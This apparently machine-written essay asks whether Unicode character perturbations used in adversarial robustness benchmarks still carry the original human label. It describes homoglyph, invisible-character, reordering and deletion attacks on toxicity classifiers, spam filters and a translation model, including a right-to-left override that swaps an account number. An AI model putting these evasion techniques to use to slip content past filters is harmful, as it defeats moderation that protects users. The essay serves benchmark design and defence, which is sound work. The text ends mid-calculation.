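# Do Unicode character perturbations preserve label meaning? Human legibility as a test of adversarial robustness benchmarks

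## What is a Unicode character perturbation, and how does a robustness benchmark use it?

A Unicode character perturbation is a deliberate change to the characters of a text. Unicode is the standard that assigns numbers to the letters, digits, symbols and control characters of the world's writing systems. Researchers use these perturbations to test text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories such as toxic and not toxic. They alter a text, run the classifier on it, and count an error if the output no longer matches the original text's category. A robustness benchmark is a standard set of such tests.

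Replacing both Latin letters a in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter а produces "pаypаl", which looks unchanged to a reader in most fonts. A program processes it as a different string because the Latin letter has the number U+0061 and the Cyrillic one U+0430, so an exact search for one string will not find the other. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a Unicode Consortium technical standard that covers characters people confuse, includes this pair as an example.

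### From stored numbers to visible text

Each Unicode character has a number, called its code point. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes how stored text reaches the screen. A file holds bits, which an encoding, now nearly always UTF-8, maps to code points. Each code point stands for an abstract character, such as "Latin small letter a", and the application displays a glyph, the shape that the current font draws for that character. Rendering is the process of turning stored code points into visible shapes. It is also affected by characters that have no shape of their own, such as those that set the direction of writing. Readers see only the rendered shapes, while a classifier receives the code points.

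One visible word can therefore have many stored forms. Each a in "paypal" can be Latin or Cyrillic, which gives 4 strings. Each of the five gaps between letters can be empty or hold a zero-width space, which takes up no room on screen. This multiplies the count by 32, giving 128 strings that look like the same six letters on most screens.

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, measured how much room there is for such swaps across 40 language varieties. (Their subject is watermarks, hidden marks in a text that show where it came from.) If a character $c$ has $|S(c)|$ possible forms, itself included, then a free choice among them carries $\log_2 |S(c)|$ bits. The average over the character frequencies $p(c)$ of a language is

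$$\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 |S(c)|$$

For English, substitute characters contributed 4.78 bits per character, and invisible characters inserted between characters added another 2.30. The total of 7.09 bits (the parts are rounded) corresponds to about 136 forms of each character. That total includes mathematical and extra-wide letters that look plainly different, so it overstates how many changes a reader would miss. When Nemecek and colleagues kept only the substitutes that Unicode allows in identifiers such as domain names, the 4.78 bits fell to 1.42. Khmer has only 2.14 bits in total, so a benchmark in English has far more possible perturbations to choose from than one in Khmer.

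A tokeniser usually cuts text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and the language model looks up a list of numbers for each one. A familiar word may have its own token, but the same word with a Cyrillic letter in it probably does not, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller and rarer pieces. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) reported that models of the time replaced an altered token with a placeholder for unknown text if it was not in their vocabulary, and that an invisible character in the middle of a word could split it into several short ones. Tokenisers that work on bytes need no placeholder, but their input still changes, because UTF-8 stores the Latin a in one byte and the Cyrillic а in two.

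Even ordinary word-counting software can miscount text that contains emojis or homoglyphs (look-alike characters with different code points). Di Cristofaro gave three corpus linguistics tools a short sentence containing both, in which a person would count 8 tokens. One tool counted 9 and the other two counted 13.

### The families, from nothing visible to plainly visible

Boucher and colleagues sorted the changes they considered imperceptible into four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. Other researchers have worked with visible changes. The order below is rough because fonts and devices display characters differently.

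A simple invisible-character perturbation is to insert a zero-width space (U+200B) between the c and the a of "cat". The text then contains four code points, but the screen still shows three letters with no gap.

Reordering controls exist for text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, such as English and Arabic, in the same line. One of them, the right-to-left override (U+202E), makes the letters after it run from right to left. A file that contains this control followed by "tac" therefore displays "cat".

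Deletion controls include the backspace character (U+0008). In a program that applies it, "cax" followed by a backspace and "t" is displayed as "cat", though the x is still in the file. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives an example in which backspaces remove "do not" from "I do not authorise this", leaving "I authorise this" on the screen. The stored and visible texts have opposite meanings, so a labeller has to decide which one to label. Boucher and colleagues note that deletions are awkward to use in practice, because copying from the screen usually loses the deleted part.

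Homoglyphs are visible characters that resemble the ones they replace, though how closely varies a good deal. Wen and colleagues kept only pairs meant to share one glyph in Unicode. They excluded pairs that people merely tend to confuse, because that resemblance depends on the font and is partly subjective. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) shows several homoglyphs of the digit 7, including at least one that is easy to read and another that looks quite different from a 7.

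Readers can see that something is odd when a letter has an added accent. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of human-written altered spellings, cites "democrāts" as an example of a machine-generated one. One way to produce it is to insert a combining macron (U+0304) after the a, which places the mark on that letter. Other look-alikes change the style of the whole letter, such as the fullwidth Ａ (U+FF21) from East Asian typesetting. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) treated look-alike swaps as one general family because letter shape matters to human readers, while language systems of the time generally didn't take it into account.

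Replacing letters with digits or symbols, as in "dem0cr@ts", is even more conspicuous, but it needs no rare characters, since 0 and @ are on every keyboard. Writers of Chinese can also split a character into its components. For example, 好 ("good") consists of 女 ("woman") and 子 ("child"), so a writer can replace it with 女子 and leave the reader to recombine the two. This takes effort because 女子 is also an ordinary word for "woman".

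### What "imperceptible" means, and who checked

*Bad Characters* defines a change to a text as imperceptible if either a renderer that follows the Unicode standard draws the altered text exactly like the original, or the difference is so slight that an average reader using common fonts would not notice it. Software can check the first condition by comparing the two rendered images, but the second is a claim about what people notice.

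Boucher and colleagues said that such changes "preserve semantic meaning perfectly". This is hard to dispute when the two images are identical, because the reader sees no difference that could change the label. When the images are only similar, whether meaning is preserved depends on how readers behave, and the paper's main text reports no experiment with readers. The thesis that includes this work, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024), lists no user study in the contents of the relevant chapter or its appendix. The researchers instead used the glyphs of Unifont, a free font with wide coverage, to judge whether a character was visible, and took their homoglyphs from Unicode's lists.

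The paper's closest thing to a reading test used character recognition software. Boucher and colleagues rendered 500 altered sentences per perturbation class as images in Unifont, ran the software on them, and passed the output to an English-French translation model. This blocked every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most of the homoglyph attacks. The original words were therefore still readable in the images, at least by software the researchers had tuned to Unifont. But the software misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, which weakly suggests that homoglyphs are not quite as harmless as the other three classes.

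Some characters that are invisible in English text can visibly change a word in another script. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that normally means "names of" but means "a letter" when a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) in the middle breaks the join between two letters. Boucher and colleagues included this character in their invisible set. The break is visible in Persian, so this case would not meet their definition, but it shows that a list of "invisible" characters needs to be checked before it is used for another script.

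### What normalisation and the confusables data undo

Some of the variety in stored text is accidental, and Unicode has long had rules for removing it. The current version of Unicode is 18.0. The corresponding editions of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) and the security standard already mentioned, officially Unicode Technical Standard 39, date from August 2026. The Unicode Consortium's preliminary release page, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), gives a total of 172,848 characters.

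Normalisation converts equivalent strings to one standard form. Normalisation Form C (NFC) handles canonical equivalence, where two sequences represent the same character and should look and behave alike. It breaks each character down as far as possible, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines the pieces, so C plus a separate cedilla becomes the single character Ç. Form KC (NFKC) also removes formatting differences, so the ligature ﬁ becomes f and i, and a superscript 5 becomes a plain 5. Removing these differences can destroy meaning, since 2⁵ becomes 25, and the Unicode Consortium tells implementers not to apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

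Neither form changes the Cyrillic а, because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. Technical Standard 39 handles such lookalikes with its confusables data, which it uses to compute a "skeleton" for each string. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* puts the file's coverage at about 6,565 characters. To compute a skeleton, a program puts the characters in display order, separates accented letters into letter and accent, drops characters that normally have no visible form, and replaces each remaining character with a prototype, which represents all the characters that look like it. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. Both versions of "paypal" have the skeleton "paypal".

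These rules treat the examples above as follows.

| Change | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space inside "cat" | stays | stays | disappears |
| Right-to-left override before "tac" | stays | stays | gives "cat" |
| "cax", backspace, "t" | stays | stays | the x stays |
| Cyrillic а in "paypal" | stays | stays | becomes Latin a |
| Accent in "democrāts" | stays | stays | stays |
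| Fullwidth Ａ | stays | becomes A | becomes A |
| "dem0cr@ts" | stays | stays | does not become "democrats" |
| 女子 for 好 | stays | stays | does not become 好 |

The Unicode Consortium designed the skeleton for comparing identifiers and says it is not for display, so it should not be treated as cleaned-up text for a classifier. It turns the digit 1 into the letter l, for instance, and may match strings that a reader would tell apart, because the data groups characters without measuring how similar their shapes are. Still, developers can use these tools to remove many hidden changes. When Nemecek and colleagues combined the full skeleton with the removal of format variants and unusual spaces, this removed their watermark in every language they tested. A model's failure rate on raw input may therefore be a poor guide to the performance of a product that cleans its input first.

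### The benchmark procedure

A benchmark builder starts from texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that people have already assigned. The builder changes some characters in each $x_i$ to get an altered text $x_i'$, keeps the old label $y_i$, and runs the classifier $f$ on both versions. The measured failure rate is the share of altered texts on which the prediction differs from the original label:

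$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i') \neq y_i\right]$$

A classifier makes some mistakes even on unaltered texts, so the benchmark uses its error rate on those texts as a baseline. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the originals and 70% of the altered texts, the benchmark counts the extra 60 percentage points as the effect of the perturbation.

Boucher and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 on 250 sentences labelled toxic in a set of Wikipedia comments. They made zero to five changes to each sentence and recorded how many sentences IBM's Toxic Content Classifier still classified correctly. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions lowered its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, and the researchers thought this was most likely because the tokeniser discarded them.

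Wen and colleagues applied the procedure to program code. They paired code snippets with correct descriptions, altered the code, and asked three GPT models whether the two matched. The right answer was always yes, because they assumed the alterations did not change the code's meaning for a human. A script did all the grading. Performance fell as the share of altered characters rose. Those models are several generations old, but the method is still in use. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested spam filters for text messages with invisible characters and homoglyphs. It also confirmed that both kinds of change survived transmission and looked the same on Android and iOS phones, which earlier work had mostly not checked.

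In the formula, $y_i$ is the label a person gave the original text $x_i$. The procedure reuses that label for the perturbed text $x_i'$ without asking anyone to read $x_i'$. A changed prediction is an error only if a person would still choose the same label for $x_i'$.

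## Why should an altered text count only if a human still gives it the original label?

A benchmark should record an error when a model gives the wrong answer. For a category like toxicity, the right answer is the label that people give a text after reading it. This judgement is the human oracle, written $O$, and in practice it is a vote among annotators. People give the original text the label $O(x)$ and the altered text the label $O(x')$, so the model $f$ makes an error on the altered text when

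$$f(x') \neq O(x')$$

The usual benchmark tests something else:

$$f(x') \neq O(x)$$

With two possible labels, these tests agree on an item exactly when $O(x') = O(x)$. If readers switch to the other label, any answer the model gives is right by one test and wrong by the other. With three or more labels, the model can also give an answer that is wrong by both. Sometimes readers cannot choose a label because the text has become unreadable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives its oracle an extra output, the "garbage class", for such inputs.

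For a text that was originally toxic, the possibilities are:

| Readers' label for the altered text | Model outputs "toxic" | Model outputs "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Correct; benchmark records a success | Wrong; benchmark records an error |
| Not toxic | Wrong; benchmark records a success | Correct; benchmark records an error |
| Unreadable | No right answer; benchmark records a success | No right answer; benchmark records an error |

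An altered text is a valid example if $O(x') = O(x)$, and invalid otherwise. The benchmark's score is only reliable for valid examples.

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that researchers compared the model's answer on the altered text, $f(x')$, with its earlier answer $f(x)$, the original true label $O(x)$, or the altered text's true label $O(x')$. The last two comparisons give the same result if every input close to the original has the same true label, an assumption they call "truth proximity". For the first to give that result too, the model must also have been right about the original. They recommend comparing with $O(x')$, partly because the other two comparisons count errors against a model that always agrees with human readers. Such a model makes no errors, but it changes its answer whenever readers change theirs, so if 6% of a benchmark's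 texts have switched labels, its measured failure rate under those comparisons is 6%.

Benchmarks use $O(x)$ mostly because it takes little effort. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the comparison with $O(x')$ as "typically not measurable", since altered inputs usually have no labels. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers usually get around this by limiting the size of the change and giving each altered input the label of its nearby original. The convention has lasted, and *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) notes that the set of changes an adversary may make often covers only the input and leaves the label as it was. Keeping the original label is fairly reliable for an image whose pixels have changed very slightly, but less so for text,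 where changing one letter can turn "it is now safe" into "it is not safe".

### How far invalid items can move the failure rate

Suppose a benchmark has a measured failure rate $e$, and a share $v$ of its items is invalid. The failure rate on the valid items depends on how many invalid items the benchmark counted as failures. If these make up a share $j$ of the whole benchmark, then valid items make up a share $1 - v$ of it, and failures on valid items make up a share $e - j$. The failure rate on valid items is therefore $(e - j)/(1 - v)$.

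At one extreme, every invalid item was a failure and $j = v$. At the other, none was and $j = 0$. This gives

$$\frac{e - v}{1 - v} \;\le\; \text{failure rate on valid items} \;\le\; \frac{e}{1 - v}$$

(If $v$ is larger than $e$, the lower bound is 0. If $e + v$ is more than 1, the upper bound is 1.)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 altered texts with 200 failures and 60 invalid items, $e$ = 20% and $v$ = 6%. If all 60 invalid texts were failures, 140 failures remain among the 940 valid texts, a rate of 14.9%. If none were, all 200 remain and the rate is 21.3%. If the model failed on invalid texts as often as on valid ones, the rate stays at 20%. The true rate is probably below 20%, because heavy alterations are likely to confuse both readers and models, but this is a guess until someone checks how many of the invalid texts were failures.

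The range is 6.4 percentage points wide, and its width depends only on $v$ as long as neither bound reaches 0% or 100%. A model with a measured failure rate of 70% would have a rate between 68.1% and 74.5% on valid texts, so nobody would change their mind about it. But invalid texts can change which of two models ranks higher. A second model with a measured rate of 17% has a range of 11.7% to 18.1%. If the first model, with a measured rate of 20%, failed on all the invalid texts and the second on none of them, the first is better on valid texts, at 14.9% against 18.1%. The uncertainty is greater still because $v$ is usually estimated from a small sample.

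*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) contains a real example from a benchmark of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. The best model classified 73.71% of the altered images correctly. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images the best model got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.27% of the benchmark. Without them, the best model's accuracy rose to 79.49%.

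That is exactly the lower bound, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the failures. Removing any invalid images from the 7,371 successes would raise the failure rate again. The raters were also few and not independent of the project. Still, for 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most raters chose the same class as the model, an answer the benchmark had counted as an error.

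### When keeping the old answer is the mistake

Reusing the original label can also hide errors. If readers find a toxic text harmless after it is altered, but the model still outputs "toxic", the benchmark counts the answer as correct. Tramèr and colleagues call it an invariance error when the human label changes but the model's answer does not. Robustness benchmarks test for sensitivity errors, in which the model's answer changes although the human label stays the same.

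Tramèr and colleagues tried to produce invariance errors in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test image to look more like that match. In one version, the program changed as few pixels as it could, about 26 out of 784 on average in the successful images. In another, it could change every pixel, but each by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. The procedure did not use any of the models under test.

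Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a human label as changed only if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit. No unaltered image met this condition, and all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. The researchers then ran an ordinary model and five models built to be robust on the altered images whose label had changed, and checked how often each model agreed with the humans. (For this step they used the most common human answer, without the 70% threshold.)

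| Type of change | Human label changed | Ordinary model agreed with humans | Robust models agreed with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Brightness, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Brightness, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

Every robust model did worse than the ordinary one on every type of change. Some were robust only to a different kind or size of change, so not every low figure contradicts a claim made about the model. People gave new labels to the images altered by hand more often than to those altered by the program. They relabelled 26% of the hand-altered images at the 0.3 limit and 88% at 0.4. The paper's counts for the few-pixel images should total 100 but add up to 107, with 55 given a new label, 34 given the original label and 18 without agreement.

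The developers of one model had proved that, for at least 87% of test images, it would still give the original label after any brightness change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered images, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered only whether the model's answer would stay the same.

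Dropping the invalid images would not have revealed this problem, because the model departed from the original label on only 4 of the 100 images. It could have failed on at most 4 of the roughly 63 valid ones, so it would still have looked excellent. To find invariance errors, researchers have to have people relabel the invalid items and then score the model against the new labels.

#### How rewarding stability can make a model worse

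Adversarial training, a common way to make a model robust, adds altered inputs to the training data with their original labels. If people would label an altered input differently, the model is trained on a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues trained several models this way, allowing larger changes for each one. As the allowed changes grew, the models scored higher on the standard robustness measure but agreed less with humans on images that people now labeled differently.

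*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. No perturbation can change its prediction, but it is useless. The toxicity test by Boucher and colleagues, described in the previous section, used only sentences labelled toxic, so a program that always outputs "toxic" would have had a failure rate of zero. Testing on harmless sentences would expose that program, but a milder bias toward "toxic" would be harder to detect.

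In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same tradeoff with their own digit classifier. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on sensitivity examples from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with humans on the hand-altered images fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then trained a model on both kinds of example, using labels from ten human participants for the invariance examples. It reached 79% on sensitivity examples and 71% on invariance examples, so human relabelling can recover part of the loss. When they retrained the ordinary model on invariance examples alone, its agreement with humans was 77.9% if the training labels came from humans and 25.9% if they came from the program that made the images.

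*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) provides some evidence from text too. The experiments used models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, which should usually preserve the label, and with antonyms, which should usually change it. Robust training of BERT, a language model from 2018, cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For the related model RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. No annotators checked these labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an antonym does not always change the answer. For example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" both imply that we should do something outdoors.

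None of these experiments altered characters, and the effect is probably weaker for that kind of change. A homoglyph seldom turns an insult into a compliment. It is more likely to make a word hard to read, and then there is no opposite label that the model could fail to predict. But a model that learns to output "toxic" for strings nobody can read might also do so for harmless text with unusual characters, such as mathematical letters or words that mix scripts. A benchmark made up only of altered toxic texts would not detect this.

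### Five standards for an acceptable change

Researchers disagree about what an altered text must preserve. The standards below are listed roughly from strictest to loosest, and each example meets its own standard but none of those above it.

| What must hold | Example |
|---|---|
| Readers do not notice the change | "paypal" with a Cyrillic а |
| Readers can make out the original words | "dem0cr@ts" for "democrats" |
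| The meaning is the same | "physician" for "doctor" |
| The label is the same | "you are a liar" for "you are a fool" |
| The content still serves the sender's purpose | a newly written advertisement for the same product |

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adopts the first standard, treating imperceptibility as necessary. The attacks by Boucher and colleagues also fall under this standard. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) likewise describes perturbations as subtle enough to escape human notice, and notes that this is harder in text than in images because people see a changed letter more easily than a changed pixel.

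Researchers who hold this standard rarely ask people what they notice. *Sample Attackability* describes manual checks as inefficient and expensive, and relies on proxies such as the number of edits or a computed similarity of meaning. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise limits a proxy distance between the original and altered texts, and counts any changed prediction within that limit as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a fully reliable proxy is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A reliable distance would place every text with the same label closer to the original than any text with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could keep one labelled example of each category and classify a new text by finding the nearest example, so the model would be unnecessary.

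The second standard, legibility, allows changes that readers notice. It dates back to the start of the field. Rauter and colleagues begin their history of adversarial examples with 2004 research on small changes that got e-mails past spam filters without making them harder to read.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes changes that are hard to see from changes whose effect on meaning is hard to notice, and adopts the second as its standard. Every word may look different under this standard, as long as the text still means the same thing.

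The fourth standard is the condition from the beginning of this section, $O(x') = O(x)$. Jacobsen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both include it in their definitions of an adversarial example. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that an attack must not change the "should-be" output, because if it does, the model is right to change its answer. Few of the works it reviewed addressed this requirement.

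The last standard comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who asked what attackers of real systems actually need. They separate two situations that matter for text:

- With a content-preserving change, the attacker starts from a given item and must keep its content. Someone who wants to send one particular threat to one particular person is in this position.
- With a content-constrained input, the attacker can make anything that carries the right sort of content. A spammer can write a completely new advertisement, and what they call a "content troll" just wants to get something objectionable onto a site.

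In the content-constrained case, there may be no original text $x$, and therefore no original label $O(x)$. The only way to score the model is then to ask people to label the text it received, which gives $O(x')$. So the label test still works when there is no original text to perturb.

A benchmark that reuses original labels requires only the fourth standard to hold. The first three are useful as evidence for it. If the label depends only on what readers see, and they see no difference, the label cannot have changed. If they can make out all the original words, it probably has not changed. The sender's purpose is less closely related to the label. A spam message with an unreadable phone number may still look like spam to everyone, but it no longer helps the spammer.

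A standard can also be too strict and leave out valid texts on which the model might fail. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had withstood many attempts to fool it with brightness changes of up to 0.3. They altered the background of each image as much as they liked but left the digit alone. People could still read the digits easily, but the classifier got none of them right. A text classifier that resists invisible characters could similarly fail on "dem0cr@ts", and a benchmark of imperceptible changes would not detect that failure.

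### When the label does not come from reading

Some labels record a fact about where a text came from. A detector of machine-written text, for example, has to say whether a person or a program wrote it. If someone swaps a few characters afterwards, the words still have the same author. The correct label stays the same for every swap, even if nobody can read the result. (Extensive rewriting is another matter, since the person who does it becomes a co-author.)

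In this case the benchmark is right to reuse the original label. No items are invalid, so $v$ is zero and every wrong prediction on an altered text is a real error. This matches one definition that Diochnos and colleagues describe, in which the model is given a corrupted copy and must predict the true label of the original.

Legibility still matters here, but for a practical reason. A student who disguises a machine-written essay so heavily that the teacher cannot read it gains nothing. The closest case in Gilmer and colleagues is malicious software, which its makers can alter freely as long as it still runs. Human perception may play no part in that case, but an essay is useful only if someone can read it. A reading test on this kind of benchmark therefore shows whether the attack would be useful to the attacker, not whether the label is correct.

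An unreadable message can still be spam if "spam" means a bulk message that the recipient did not ask for, but it may not be if "spam" means a message that annotators recognise as an advertisement or a scam. Two benchmarks with the same label name could therefore need different checks, depending on how their builders obtained the labels.

### Senders who accept some loss of legibility

A serious objection to filtering out altered texts that are hard to read is that real senders do not need perfect text. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches, cropping the picture or filming a television screen to get past automatic detection. Viewers put up with this because they want to see the fight. Spammers and trolls also accept obvious changes. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable.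 If readers are willing to puzzle out a message, a benchmark that discards it could miss a real attack.

This is a good argument against requiring invisibility, but a much weaker one against requiring that the label stay the same. A text can be ugly, slow to read and obviously tampered with, and still be valid if people label it toxic. The requirement excludes only texts that people no longer label that way. If nobody can tell that a message is an insult, it has not insulted anyone, so there is little reason to count the model's failure to flag it as an error.

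The difficult cases are texts that only some people can read. Suppose four out of ten annotators recognise a threat and the other six see nonsense. Under a majority vote, the text is invalid. But if someone posts it to 1,000 similar readers, about 400 will understand the threat, which may be enough for the person posting it. The objection is right about this case, because a majority vote determines the correct label but does not measure how much harm the text can still do.

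Benchmark builders can publish the share of readers who gave each altered text its original label, along with the majority label. Those readers should resemble the people the sender wants to reach, since people who use altered spellings every day will read them more easily than outsiders. Counting every changed prediction as an error instead would give the same weight to a threat that four readers in ten understand and a string that nobody can read.

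## What must hold for a change of characters to leave the label unchanged?

A benchmark builder who keeps the original label for an altered text is assuming six things:

1. The screen displays the text as the person who altered it intended (rendering).
2. The reader takes each visible shape for the intended letter or digit (characters).
3. The reader puts the intended words together (words).
4. Those words still mean what the original meant (meaning).
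5. The label depends only on that meaning (task).
6. The alteration itself tells the reader nothing about the label (evidence).

If all six hold, the label stays the same, apart from the disagreement that would arise anyway if annotators labelled the unaltered text twice. The reverse isn't true, because a reader can misread a word in a long insult and still label it toxic. The share of texts that meet every condition is therefore a lower bound on the share of valid examples. If $p_i$ is the share of texts that meet condition $i$ among those that meet all the earlier ones, then

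$$\text{share of valid examples} \;\ge\; p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6$$

If every $p_i$ is 98%, the product is 88.6%. Six assumptions that each look safe can leave 11.4% of a benchmark in doubt.

### Does the reader see the intended text?

Some characters never reach the reader's screen intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested this by sending altered text messages from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and RCS, a newer messaging service that runs over the internet. Each phone received ten messages of each type over each service. Invisible characters and homoglyphs came through intact on both phones. Reordering failed because the messaging app corrupted the right-to-left override while the sender was typing, so the paper dropped reordering from its list of realistic changes.

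That makes 40 messages of each type, enough to show that these phones display the characters properly, though another app or font might not. The researchers did the inspection themselves and knew what they had changed, so the check covers rendering but not whether a recipient would notice something odd.

Fonts matter because, as Boucher and colleagues point out, a font designer can give a supposedly invisible character a visible shape. If a font has no glyph for a rare character, most systems display a placeholder such as a box, so a homoglyph that looks right on the researcher's computer could appear as an empty box on an annotator's. Deletions depend on the software, because a program that ignores backspace characters will show the letters that should have disappeared.

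Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, wanted to hide marks in documents so that owners could later check whether someone had trained a language model on them. To find invisible characters, they took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters and displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They rejected any character that showed a glyph, such as the Arabic number sign (U+0600), or changed the layout, such as the right-to-left override. This eliminated 45% of the candidates and left 130, so Unicode's category is not enough to establish that a character is invisible.

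Li and colleagues warn that some of those 130 invisible characters may still show a glyph or add space in certain browsers or editors, and that the left-to-right override (U+202D) can affect right-to-left text. They removed the nine remaining direction controls and used the other 121 characters.

Far fewer characters survived in PDF files. With the font DejaVu Sans, only 20 of the 130 stayed invisible and remained in the text that software extracted. With Helvetica, only 2 did. All 130 survived in posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. If annotators read a PDF while the model processes the original file, they may be judging different strings. The difference is harmless when the lost characters have no visible effect, but not when they control the order of letters or how they join. Nemecek and colleagues used four invisible characters in most scripts, but in Arabic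 script and several South and Southeast Asian scripts they left out the two that affect joining.

#### Readers who listen

Blind and partially sighted people often use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen. It works from the stored characters, much as a classifier does, so text that looks normal can sound wrong. The Eclectic Light Company's *When you shouldn’t use unconventional Unicode text* (2020) notes that sighted people easily read styled Unicode letters, although they are not actually Latin letters. Scope, a disability charity, warns that screen readers may skip such letters or read out their names, so that a stylised t becomes "mathematical sans-serif script t". A sighted annotator could therefore label a threat as toxic when a screen-reader user would hear nothing or a series of character names.

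The result also depends on the software version. Roselli (2021) reports in *Blaming Screen Readers 🚩×5* that TalkBack, the screen reader for Android, used to ignore the characters that imitate bold and italic text but now reads them as ordinary letters. Not everyone has the newest version, because it may require a newer browser or device and because a failed update can leave people without a tool they depend on. Deque, an accessibility company, reports that screen readers differ widely in which punctuation marks and symbols they speak. A screen reader that skips the @ in "dem0cr@ts" would leave a gap in the word.

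These practitioners' observations are a good reason not to assume that a result from sighted annotators applies to everyone, though they don't measure how often listeners recover a word or change a label. A benchmark builder who wants to include screen-reader users would have to test with them and report which screen reader and version the participants used.

### Is the account number 1234 or 4321?

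Boucher and colleagues give an example in which the visible text differs from the stored text. The screen shows "Send money to account 1234". The file contains the digits 4321 after a right-to-left override, which displays them in reverse. A model translating the sentence into French followed the stored order and produced an instruction to send money to account 4321.

This is an error by the human-oracle test, because people see 1234 and so a correct translation contains 1234. But there is also a case for the model's answer, since the file contains 4321. If someone copies the number into a banking form that discards the override, the money goes to account 4321.

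Two of the defences that Boucher and colleagues suggest resolve the conflict, but they lead to different account numbers. An application can remove the direction controls before it displays the text, so that the user and the model both get 4321. Or it can put the stored characters into display order before the model processes them, so that both get 1234.

Which number is right depends on what the label is supposed to describe. A toxicity label describes how people judge what they read, so it should depend on the visible text, whereas a label for which account a payment program will use should depend on the stored characters. Boucher and colleagues' definition of an imperceptible change assumes the visible text, as does a vote among annotators reading a screen. A benchmark builder should say which text the label refers to and record how the annotators' software displayed it, because a messaging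 app that drops the override would show one recipient 4321 while another sees 1234.

The conflict doesn't affect every label. A demand to send money to account 4321 is just as likely to be spam as the same demand with account 1234, so the example would be valid in a test of spam filters even if nobody could agree on the account number.

### Why a long sentence survives and an account number does not

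Readers of ordinary prose rarely depend on any one character. Boucher and colleagues note that "rn" looks like "m" in most sans-serif fonts, but a reader who sees "modern kitchen" will not mistake the first word for "modem". Context doesn't help in "Please ask Arnie to call", where the same confusion produces "Amie", a name that fits just as well. Nor does it help a reader tell whether a character in a password is a lowercase l, a capital I or the digit 1.

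The difference is redundancy, the extra information in language that lets readers work out a damaged part from the rest. Few strings of letters are words, and grammar and topic rule out most of those. If one letter of "elephant" is unreadable, no other common word fits, but if the middle letter of "cat" is unreadable, "cot" and "cut" fit too, and the reader needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them. Experiments are needed to measure how often people actually make such mistakes, for example by taking "man" for "ban". In an account number, any digit could follow any other, so the surrounding digits don't help the reader identify one that is hard to read.

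A hypothetical calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a reader misidentifies 2% of altered characters, independently of one another. If someone alters all the digits of an eight-digit account number, the reader gets the whole number right with probability

$$0.98^8 = 85.1\%$$

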